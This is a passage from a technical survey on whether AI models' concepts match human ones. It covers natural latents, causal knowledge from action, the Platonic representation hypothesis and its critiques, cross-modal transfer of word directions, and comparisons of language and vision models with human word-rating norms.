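Alice can tell from either the video or the transcript that there is a dog. If Bob's latent explains everything that connects videos with their transcripts, it must determine whether there is a dog. So the guarantee covers "dog", even if Bob calls it something else or spreads it over a thousand numbers.

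The dog's exact pose appears only in the video. Bob could explain every link between the video and the transcript without representing which paw is off the ground, so Alice can't be sure that he represents it. Last week's agreement may appear only in the transcript, because the video would look much the same if the man were a thief who had made up a convincing story. A latent that explains the links could leave out the agreement too.

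A concept can fail this test without being private, because the result depends on how someone divides the evidence. Two cameras would both record the pose. Two halves of a longer transcript might both mention the agreement, and so might the transcript and a text message from the week before. For concepts like the agreement, a second document could help more than a camera.

The natural latent for this pair, if there is one, is the whole set of facts that Alice can recover from either source alone. The dog is only one part of that set. The video and the transcript also share the park and the handover, and a latent that left these out would not mediate between them.

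### What another modality changes

Adding a modality adds observables, and the effect depends on how strictly one defines redundancy. Suppose a text-only model has learned from the two halves of a transcript, and its developers add the video as a third part. If a concept has to be recoverable from every part on its own, the extra part can only disqualify concepts. For example, the concept of last week's agreement would be disqualified if both halves mention the agreement but the video doesn't show it.

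*Natural Latents: The Math* uses a looser condition for more than two parts, requiring only that the concept be recoverable when any one part is missing. Adding a part can therefore make a concept qualify. If the speakers mention the dog only in the first half of the transcript, someone who loses that half can't recover it from the text, but can still see it in the video. The agreement also qualifies, because either half of the transcript is enough to recover it. But Bob's latent now has to account for the links among all three parts, and the error bound grows with the number of parts.

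A new modality can upset a second condition, agreement on observables. A text-only model assigns no probability to any video, so the theorem doesn't cover concepts it might share with a person across a video and a transcript. At most, the model and the person agree about text, so the theorem's guarantee covers only concepts that are redundant across different pieces of text.

A vision-language model comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but many such models predict words from images without predicting the images. They learn how likely a transcript is given a video, but not how likely the video itself is, and the theorem requires both. Models that also generate video come closer still, although the clips people upload are a poor sample of what a person sees in a day.

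Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observables, so a model that has never smelled a dog could still qualify. But the agents must agree about the parts in question, and agreement on familiar examples is weak evidence that they do. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that image classifiers label ordinary apples as people do, but label an apple a toaster after a small adversarial change to the picture.

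### What action adds

A model with a camera can still only watch, and watching doesn't always reveal what causes what. Suppose it watches a machine with a lever and a bell. In 40 per cent of the footage the lever is up and the bell is ringing, and in another 40 per cent the lever is down and the bell is silent. In 10 per cent the lever is up and the bell is silent, and in the remaining 10 per cent the lever is down and the bell is ringing. These figures fit perfectly whether the lever works the bell or the bell's mechanism lifts the lever.

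A robot could find out by raising the lever. If the lever works the bell, the bell should ring 80 per cent of the time. If the bell's mechanism lifts the lever, raising the lever won't affect the bell, which should ring 50 per cent of the time, its overall rate. Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that the direction of causation generally can't be identified from the joint probabilities of two variables alone, and watching the lever and bell provides only those probabilities. Alice could hold one explanation and Bob the other, and they would agree on every observable until one of them moved the lever.

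An agent can also learn what causes what without acting. Video often helps by showing what happened first, and people write down the results of their own experiments. A text-only model can learn from a manual that the lever rings the bell.

Recordings of action can also mislead, because the people whose movements robots copy act for reasons. If the operator raises the lever only after hearing the bell, the recordings contain the same ambiguity as the footage. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested a remedy: adding small, deliberate randomness to the demonstrators' actions. As the randomness increased, the method recovered the causal structure more sharply, and its errors on adversarial tests fell by orders of magnitude. But the randomness also disrupted tasks that needed close coordination, and the method's guarantees did not extend to changes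 in layout.

Richens and Everitt work out what an agent must have learned about causation if it copes well with many changes to its environment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses a thermostat to show why coping requires knowledge. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it calls for more output whenever the room gets colder, making the room colder still. An agent that kept the room comfortable after any such rewiring would need to track what each device does.

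Richens and Everitt measure failure as regret, the gap between an agent's expected utility and the highest expected utility it could have achieved. They consider an agent that knows how its environment has been altered and keeps its regret to at most δ under every alteration. The alterations include fixing a variable at some value, flipping it, hiding some of the agent's observations, and random mixtures of these. For almost all decision problems that meet their assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's error is zero if the agent is optimal, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

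The proof shows how to extract the model. In Levine's illustration, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose treatment A cures a share *a* of patients with the condition, treatment B cures a share *b* of patients without it, and neither cures anyone else. An experimenter gives patients the condition with probability α, and slowly raises α until the agent switches from B to A. At that point the agent expects the same cure rate from both, so α*a* = (1 − α)*b*. If it switches at α = 0.4, it believes that *a* is 1.5 times *b*. The agent's choices alone reveal this belief about causes, and similar experiments reveal the rest of the model.

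This is a strong reason to expect causal knowledge in any agent that adapts well, including one that learned mostly from text, but a weaker reason to think that training on action supplies that knowledge. The original theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its utility. That assumption holds for a doctor making a diagnosis but not for a robot moving a cup, so the theorem excludes most of what robots do.

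Later results relax some of the assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the earlier work in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, although an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have. Coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than taking on new tasks in a familiar one.

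*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the limit on the agent's worst performance with a limit on its average performance. It recovers causal knowledge about what an action would do, but this knowledge does not settle counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who died after an operation would have lived without it. People often need to know this before they will say the surgeon harmed the patient.

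Levine adds that the theorem shows only that a causal model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show how, or whether, the agent represents that model internally. He also asks whose latent variables the recovered model would use, and suggests natural latents and a related theory called condensation as a first answer. A care robot might predict exactly how any patient's arm will respond to any push, and so handle it well in every room, without having a variable for whether the patient agreed to be moved.

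## Whether models trained on different modalities come to agree

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which one agent's concepts are certain to have counterparts in another's, but it doesn't establish whether the networks developers train meet those conditions. To find out, researchers have checked whether a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text treat the same things as similar. If they do, the text-only model may already have learned much of what it would have learned from pictures.

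### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a single way of representing the world, whatever modality they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that things cast on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a large enough model recovers the statistics of the world that produced them.

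The hypothesis challenges the expectation that grounding will bring a model's concepts closer to human ones. If pictures and text lead to the same representation, a text-only model will become partly grounded in the visible world without training on any pictures. Huh and colleagues draw this conclusion and suggest that the main benefit of training on both could be that a model needs less data.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so models trained on many tasks are more likely to end up with similar ones. Larger models are also more likely to find the best solution, if there is one, and neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

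They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. A model learns to tell pairs of events that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. The best such model gives any two events *a* and *b* a similarity equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a lemon appears in 1 moment out of 100, a knife in 1 out of 50, and both together in 1 out of 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 moment out of 5,000. They appear together five times as often, so their pointwise mutual information is log 5, or about 1.6.

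Suppose every event has exactly one photograph and one word. The photographs of the lemon and the knife then occur together as often as the words "lemon" and "knife" do. A model trained on the photographs and a model trained on the words will both arrive at 1.6, and they will agree about every other pair.

Huh and colleagues computed one representation of colours from which colours occur near each other in small photographs, and took others from language models. All of them arranged colours roughly as human perception does.

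Most things are further from the ideal, because images and text convey different information about them. A photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description of a total solar eclipse contains everything an onlooker sees. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof fails in such cases, and suggest that two models can then agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. (Natural latents have a similar limit, since they cover only what someone could recover from either source alone.) The limit could be low for a concept like consent, which a photograph often doesn't show.

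### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the *k* other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it, then made the same kind of list for its caption using the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all the items.

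In an invented example with five captioned photographs and *k* = 2, the vision model gives more weight to the setting and the language model gives more weight to the animal.

| Photograph | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog on a beach | horse on a beach, empty beach | horse on a beach, dog on a sofa | 1 of 2 |
| horse on a beach | dog on a beach, empty beach | dog on a beach, dog on a sofa | 1 of 2 |
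| dog on a sofa | cat on a sofa, dog on a beach | cat on a sofa, dog on a beach | 2 of 2 |
| cat on a sofa | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | 2 of 2 |
| empty beach | dog on a beach, horse on a beach | dog on a beach, horse on a beach | 2 of 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated models would already score 0.5 on average, because each list contains two of the four other photographs. For lists of *k* neighbours from a collection of *n* items, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about *k*/*n* when *n* is large.

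Huh and colleagues set *k* to 10, so the chance level for their 1,024 items was about 0.01. Agreement between language and vision models rose as either kind of model improved, and also when the captions were more detailed. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two models had an average of 1.6 neighbours in common out of ten, about sixteen times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether the mismatch in the other 8.4 was noise or a real difference.

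### How size inflates the scores

A second common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items and not just near neighbours. Like RSA, it compares two tables, here of similarities. The researcher centres each table, so that every row and column averages zero, then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the overall size of the tables gives the score:

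CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

K and L are the centred tables. Two tables that differ only in scale score 1. The studies below compute RSA from the rank order of the distances, so every pair counts equally, whereas CKA gives most weight to the strongest contrasts in the data.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that larger models represent each input with more numbers. CKA effectively compares every number in one model's representation with every number in the other's and squares the correlations, so chance correlations add up instead of cancelling out. The largest language model in the test represented each caption with 8,192 numbers, eight times the number of captions.

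Larger models also tend to have more layers, each with its own representation. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 768 scores produced by chance will be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They do this 200 times and set the new zero at a score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles reach. For example, if the real captions score 0.40 and that threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

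Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 pictures. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they concluded that most of the apparent convergence on this measure was due to size. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, whose chance level doesn't depend on the length of the lists, hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after correction. They therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's pupil Aristotle, that models come to agree about which things are neighbours but not about how far apart they are.

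### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two models can agree on a picture's nearest neighbour because there are few similar pictures to choose from. If the collection contains only two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in almost any model. If it contains thousands, a car's nearest neighbour might be one photographed from the same angle in a vision model, but one of the same make in a language model.

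Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection. They compared DINOv2, a 2023 vision model trained without captions or labels, with OpenLLaMA, a language model from the same year. With *k* = 10, the score fell from 0.135 for the original 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. At the larger size, the two models share on average less than one neighbour for every twelve pictures.

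Chance alone would give a score below one in a million, so 0.008 still reflects a real relationship. But identical representations would agree however large the collection became, and models of the same modality came much closer to this. When Koepke and colleagues counted only the nearest neighbour, the score for pictures and captions fell from 0.058 to 0.001 as the collection grew. The score for two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed at about 0.6, and the score for two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These comparisons favour agreement, because each pair shares a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP, two vision models with different recipes, agreed less, but their score also held up far better than the score across modalities.

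The score across modalities also barely changed when Koepke and colleagues increased *k* with the size of the collection, keeping it at about 1 per cent, the same proportion as ten neighbours out of 1,024. They use this to reinterpret the finding of Gröger and colleagues, arguing that the neighbourhoods that survived the correction for size were never really local. In a collection of 15 million pictures, 1 per cent is 150,000, enough for a neighbourhood to cover a category as broad as "vehicles". The "local" agreement that remained and the "global" agreement that vanished would then both measure the same broad categories.

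They add that Gröger and colleagues used the original Wikipedia captions, which are often terse and may not describe the picture. When Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write longer captions for the same 1,024 pictures, CKA reached 0.82 even after the correction. So the correction removes most of the evidence that agreement grows with size, but considerable broad agreement remains when the captions describe the pictures.

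Koepke and colleagues point out that the mutual nearest-neighbour score can fall even when the models have not become less alike. When they paired each caption with up to twelve generated pictures, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA stayed almost the same. The score fell because a picture's nearest neighbours were now other pictures of the same caption, while the language model's nearest neighbours were other captions. A fall in this score is therefore convincing only alongside a comparison that holds everything else constant, such as the pairs of models from the same modality.

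### Broad agreement and fine disagreement

Koepke and colleagues tested what the models share on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with captions of up to 500 words written by Gemini. They compared the agreement between vision and language models with a "vision ceiling", the level at which good vision models agree with one another. Agreement across modalities reached 83 to 92 per cent of this ceiling on CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent on RSA.

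CKA and RSA give different results because they weight the directions in a representation differently. Representations vary much more along some directions than others. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions of each model's representations, RSA across modalities was 0.75. With all the directions included, it was 0.55. Along the weaker directions, items were arranged similarly among vision models and among language models, so these directions weren't noise, but the arrangements differed between the two kinds of model. The three strongest directions account for about 80 per cent of the weight in CKA, which is why it makes the models look so similar.

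One of their results fits less neatly with the idea that the models agree broadly but disagree on fine detail. When they computed RSA separately within each category, comparing at most fifty photographs of the same kind of thing, agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision ceiling, closer than for the whole collection. A language model's representation of a well-described terrier evidently contains some information about which other terriers look like it.

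The gap might only reflect what the captions left out. Longer captions helped at first, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still below the ceiling. Language models given the same long captions agreed with one another almost perfectly. In a collection of a million Wikipedia pictures, longer captions also raised the mutual nearest-neighbour scores, but the scores still fell as the collection grew. Even a 500-word caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows, and it contains only what another model put into words, so these tests can't entirely rule out missing information as the cause.

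Sound and video followed a similar pattern. As the collections grew to 100,000 clips, agreement with a language model fell if *k* was small and fixed, but stayed steady if *k* was 1 per cent of the collection. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video model but no more with the audio model, though Koepke and colleagues think the very short audio captions may explain the audio result. Gröger and colleagues found that agreement with video models rose clearly as language models improved, but only for large video models.

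The original trend is also weaker in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues measured 55 language models, including 36 that were not in the 2024 study. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less well than guessing the average. The trend partly continued on tests closer to next-word prediction. These measurements require access to a model's internal states, so they cover only models with published weights, which excludes the strongest commercial ones.

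Broad agreement is still useful, and can help match words to pictures better than Bender and Koller expected. They argued that a model given English text and photographs, with nothing to connect them, could not match a question to a picture. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review experiments that did something close to this. One method received pictures from ten categories and the ten category names, without any examples of correct pairs, and matched them using only the distances within each set. It classified 51 per cent of the pictures correctly, against 10 per cent by chance. In another experiment, a simulated learner that already knew roughly 21 words matched two new words to two new pictures correctly about 80 per cent of the time.

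Broad agreement is enough to tell cats from lorries, but the boundary gap is about hard cases. These depend on finer distinctions, and vision and language models agree less on those.

### Which pictures they agree about

Agreement also varies from picture to picture, which an average doesn't show. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, ranked the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures by how consistently four vision models represented them. Vision and language models agreed up to twice as much on the most consistently represented pictures as on the least consistently represented ones. The study doesn't establish what the pictures in each group have in common.

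Some evidence suggests that the models agree about what pictures mean, not just how they look. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) measured how well one model's representations could be predicted from another's with a linear formula. Removing the main objects from photographs and leaving only the background made the predictions much worse, while turning the photographs grey made no notable difference.

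The same study provides one of the few direct links to human judgement. It used a thousand cases in which people had chosen between two pictures generated from the same prompt. In every pair of models tested, the vision model and the language model agreed more about the pictures people preferred than about the ones they rejected. People may have preferred those pictures because they were clearer or matched the prompt more closely, and either would also make the models' task easier. The result therefore suggests that models and people tend to agree on which picture fits a description, but it doesn't show that they share the concepts in that description.

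### Moving a word from one model to another

All these studies compare representations without testing what the models do with them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such comparisons can't settle what a representation is about. If a state inside a model responds to dogs, and also to foxes at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and be right each time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Even if two models had identical tables of distances, that wouldn't show which of these either model represents. The essay suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to take into account how models use their representations in tasks.

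Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, change one model's internal states using material from another. They use the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to each number in a model's internal state affects the chance that the model will produce a given word. Averaging these effects over many passages of text gives a direction for the word. Pushing the internal state in the "elephant" direction makes the model more likely to produce "elephant".

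Each model has its own set of directions, in its own coordinates. Murphy and Brostow looked for a rotation that would turn one model's set to match another's. A rotation can't stretch or squash anything, so it can match the two sets only to the extent that they already have the same shape. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on other words.

In their main example, they subtracted the "dog" direction from the "elephant" direction in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. They rotated the result and added it to the internal representation of a photograph of a dog in Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. When asked what was in the photograph, Qwen answered "elephant". Across 24 such swaps, directions from three text-only models made Qwen name the new object 91 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for its own directions. When they applied a swap to only half of a picture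 containing two dogs, Qwen usually reported the new object in that half alone.

The alteration changed some of the inferences that go with the concept, as well as the name. Murphy and Brostow asked ten questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it was alive, had wheels or could fly. Where the old and new objects called for different answers, the altered model gave the new object's answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without the alteration. But part of the effect was cruder, since the same directions also made the model name the new object in 26 per cent of plain grey images.

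This is better evidence than a correlation, because the transferred direction changed what the model did. It also partly meets one of the requirements for grounding set out earlier, that a simple translation fitted to some concepts should work on concepts held out of the fitting. But Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, so it could have learned the arrangement of its words from the text.

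To address that possibility, Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 vision models that had learned only to sort ImageNet photographs into numbered categories, without ever receiving the categories' names. Transfer worked both ways in all 437 pairings with language models, and a rotated word direction multiplied the odds of the right category by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was only 23 per cent as strong as that of the vision model's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, and the intended category beat all of them in 47 per cent of tests, against 29 per cent by chance. A direction for one breed of dog therefore carried over mainly as a direction for dogs in general.

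The results are therefore compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues. The 24 swaps in the VLM involved just 12 common kinds of object, and telling a dog from an elephant requires only broad agreement. When Murphy and Brostow tried directions from text-only models on an image generator, the generator drew the new object 55 per cent of the time for 40 kinds of object, but only 26 per cent for another 229. None of these tests involved concepts like harm or promise, which have no typical appearance.

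The numbered categories also reflect human influence. ImageNet's designers took them from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. A model that learns to sort the photographs into those categories learns distinctions that English speakers had already made, even if nobody tells it the categories' names.

Vision models trained without labels can be used to test how much labels matter. Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to several versions of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 to compute directions for the categories. These directions agreed less with those of language models than directions from the same networks with randomised weights did. The networks' ordinary representations did agree with those of language models, so training without labels does produce some shared structure. A shared way of turning that structure into an answer seems to depend on the labels.

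A more favourable test compared eight video models, trained to recognise numbered human actions, with five text-only language models on 40 of those actions. The two groups agreed, more strongly in their directions than in their ordinary representations. Directions also transferred successfully between V-JEPA 2, a video model trained without labels, and other video models. But this transfer used a more elaborate classifier that V-JEPA 2's developers had trained on 174 labelled actions, so it is hard to say how much the human labels contributed.

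### A shared world or shared data

The remaining agreement has two main explanations. One is that the models learn about the same world. Dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble lorries, and both photographs and sentences reflect that. The other is that the models learn from data made by the same people. Photographers photograph things people care about, caption writers describe what they think is worth mentioning, and researchers sort the results into categories with English names. Two models might therefore agree because their data reflect the same human choices.

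Human choices shape training data even when it has no labels. DINOv2's developers assembled its 142 million training images partly by searching for pictures similar to those in ImageNet and other curated collections. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as people do, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds would work as well.

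Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations learned from different modalities share a structure, but reject the conclusion that it is the structure of fundamental reality. They point out that it might come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth under which people collected all the data.

The experiments don't clearly separate the explanations. Colour is among the better evidence that models agree because they learn about the same world, since nobody arranges neighbouring colours in a photograph to match the way people write about them. Murphy and Brostow tested whether simple word statistics could explain why language models have similar directions. Removing those statistics lowered the agreement only from 0.78 to 0.72 on CKA, so the models share more than a record of which words occur together, though they still learned it from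 text that people wrote. Word vectors computed from such statistics alone, when rotated into Qwen3-VL, changed the object it named 51 per cent of the time.

If a shared world is the main cause of agreement, models and people should agree best on categories determined mostly by nature, such as animal species or materials. That agreement should last as models improve and gain new sensors. But the models would be converging on the world rather than on people, so their concepts would differ from human ones wherever the human ones are mistaken, as the concept of miasma was. Models would also be less likely to share a concept like "weed", which depends on what gardeners want.

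If models agree mainly because they share training data, they should match the people who made the data, both on categories that people define, such as weeds and weddings, and on natural kinds such as wolves. This is the more hopeful explanation for concepts like consent, which people write about constantly. But pictures would then contribute little, since text already contains most of what people have recorded about consent. Models would also best match the people who write and post a lot, and the match could weaken as models learn more from simulations, other models' output or robots' own cameras.

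If two models were trained on shared data, their agreement would also be poor evidence that either is right, because both could have picked up the same error from the same source. Models can agree with one another more than they agree with people, so comparing two models is no substitute for asking people.

A stronger test would compare a language model with a vision model trained on images that nobody had chosen, such as footage from cameras fixed to wild animals or to robots moving around a building. If the two still agreed, the world they share would be a better explanation than people's choice of images. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that robotics had not yet shown the convergence they found between vision and language. They attributed this partly to expensive, slow hardware, which limits how much data robots can collect.

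## Whether images, sound and action make everyday concepts more human-like

Two models can agree with each other and still differ from people, so researchers also have to compare models with people directly. Psychologists had already collected much of the human data as rating norms, which are average ratings of many words on scales such as "experienced by touch". Researchers can ask a model the same questions and check how closely its ratings follow the human ones.

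### Rating 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 English words, including "flower", "hoof" and "justice". The human ratings came from the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how exciting a word is, how big the thing it names is and how easily it calls up a mental picture. The study used seven of these scales, none of which concerns a particular sense or movement. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, or by moving each of five body parts. The sixth sense was interoception, which covers feelings inside the body such as hunger.

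Xu and colleagues tested two models they classed as text-only, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and two they classed as trained on images too, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The OpenAI models were the spring 2023 versions. The models got nearly the same instructions as the human volunteers. But when the researchers asked how much the model itself experienced a word through its senses, they kept getting the reply that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. The ratings therefore measure a model's knowledge of human experience, which is a fair test of a concept but not of whether the model experiences anything.

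People disagree about these ratings too, so nobody should expect a model to match a person better than other people do. For each scale, Xu and colleagues correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people, and individual people's ratings with one another. A model passed if its agreement with people was not detectably lower than people's agreement with each other.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini | Passes in all |
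|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general scales | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
| Six senses | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Five parts of the body | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The share of passes falls from more than half on the general scales to a sixth on the senses and a tenth on movement. The human baseline for the senses was less precise, with only 105 pairs of people per scale compared with 22,730 for the general scales. That imprecision would have raised the share of passes on the senses rather than lowered it, because it makes a real gap easier to miss.

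GPT-4 got all six of the passes on the eleven scales for the senses and movement. Gemini was also trained on images but passed none of them, so image training was evidently not enough by itself.

Xu and colleagues also applied RSA to the ratings. They treated each word's ratings as a list of numbers, so that "pasta" lies close to "noodles" and further from "roses", which also rate high for smell but differ in taste and appearance. Agreement between the OpenAI models and people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

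The paper offers two explanations for the weakness on movement. Writers may seldom describe how they move, or concepts of movement may depend on having a body. If descriptions are scarce, developers could fix the weakness with more text, such as physiotherapy manuals and dance notes. If the concepts depend on having a body, only something like robot training would help.

### How much of the gain came from pictures

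Xu and colleagues looked for an effect of vision by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM 2. If training on images caused the newer models' gains, the gains should be largest on scales closely linked to sight. They measured this link by correlating people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for vision. The correlation was strong for how easily a word calls up a mental picture (0.69) and for concreteness (0.62), and almost zero for taste (0.01).

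As predicted, the gains varied with how strongly each scale was linked to sight. This accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains across the 18 scales and about 26 per cent in Gemini's. The models improved on touch as well as vision, perhaps because people can often see that a thing is rough or soft.

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than the addition of images. OpenAI has published little about how it built either model, but the two probably also differ in size, in the amount and quality of their training text, and in how human feedback shaped their answers. Any of these differences could improve the ratings. Comparing models from different companies would be even less informative, because almost everything would differ. Xu and colleagues present the analysis as a pilot and acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of vision.

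Some of their figures suggest that other changes mattered a good deal. In the comparison with individual people, GPT-3.5 was furthest behind on taste, at 2.8 standard deviations below the human benchmark, while GPT-4 was level with the benchmark, at 0.05. This was the largest improvement on any of the 18 scales, and taste had the weakest link to sight. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek trained it on text alone, so a model can evidently reach that level without images.

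Whether GPT-4 counts as a text-only or a multimodal model is unsettled. Hauptman and colleagues treated a GPT-4 from the same month as text-only in their study of blind and sighted adults.

### The same model before and after image training

A cleaner test compares a vision-language model (VLM) with the language model its developers built it from. If both receive the same written questions and no pictures, any difference in their answers comes from the extra training. Four such studies reached rather different conclusions.

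*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports the result most favourable to grounding. It compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's text-only model from 2024, with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them. On seven sets of written questions about topics such as science, everyday physics and social situations, the smaller vision model answered 77.5 per cent correctly, against 68.0 per cent for its text-only counterpart. For the larger pair, the figures were 85.5 and 78.8 per cent. The vision models' advantage was greater on more concrete questions, whose words refer to things people can perceive more directly.

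Roy and colleagues also had the larger models rate the concreteness of individual words. The vision model's ratings were slightly closer to people's overall, with an average divergence of 9.4, compared with 10.1 for the text-only model. The vision model's ratings also became reliably closer to people's as words became more concrete, but the text-only model's did not. Inside the vision models, highly concrete words lay closer together.

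These results are what someone who believes in grounding would predict, but part of the smaller vision model's lead may come from the smaller text-only model's trouble with the answer format. One of the seven question sets, PIQA, asks which of two ways of doing something would work, so guessing should give 50 per cent. The larger text-only model scored 54 per cent, but the smaller one scored only 35, which is far enough below chance to suggest that it had trouble with the format. The smaller vision model scored 72 per cent. If the seven sets count equally, its average lead over the smaller text-only model is about 12 points, or about 8 without PIQA. Format trouble could have affected the other sets less visibly.

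It is also unclear how pictures could have had this effect. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's paper on Llama 3 as arguing for freezing the language part of a model during image training, so that the model doesn't get worse at handling text. If Meta did this with the models that Roy and colleagues tested, image training left the part that reads a written question unchanged. Both models should then give much the same answer to a prompt without a picture, and a gain of nearly ten points would need some other explanation.

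A second model family gave the opposite result on concreteness. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5, a text-only model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its vision counterpart Qwen2.5-VL to rate the concreteness of about 2,000 words from 1 to 5. With no picture in the prompt, the text-only model's typical error was 0.75 points and the vision model's was 0.98. The gap was wider on concrete words (0.77 against 1.14) than on abstract ones, although any benefit from seeing objects should have appeared on the concrete words.

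### Knowing that a dog is a mammal, and using it

To find out what image training changes, Qin and colleagues tested seven pairs of models on their knowledge of categories, such as that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal. Each test began with a written description of a scene, such as a dog on a yellow surfboard. The model then had to say whether the scene included any mammals. It also answered four similar questions about categories the dog didn't belong to, such as fruits, and earned credit only if it got all five right.

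The vision-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test included no pictures. Qin and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on pictures might have improved the model's knowledge of which things belong to which categories, or it might have made the model better at using knowledge it already had.

Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a cat is an animal, or a vehicle, the two models in most pairs scored about the same. The researchers also used RSA to compare how the two models in each pair arranged words internally. The correlation was 0.95 or higher in every pair, and both models matched WordNet's categories about equally well, at around 0.4.

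The differences appeared when the models had a task to do. Questions about a true category were easier to separate from questions about a false one in Qwen2.5-VL than in the text-only Qwen2.5. The similarity between the vision model's representations of, say, "dog" and "mammal" within a question was also a better predictor of whether it would answer correctly. The vision model did particularly well on categories whose members look alike, such as equines. In the text-only model, this link with appearance was weaker and could have been due to chance. Pictures may therefore have contributed something specific, though Qin and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish a cause.

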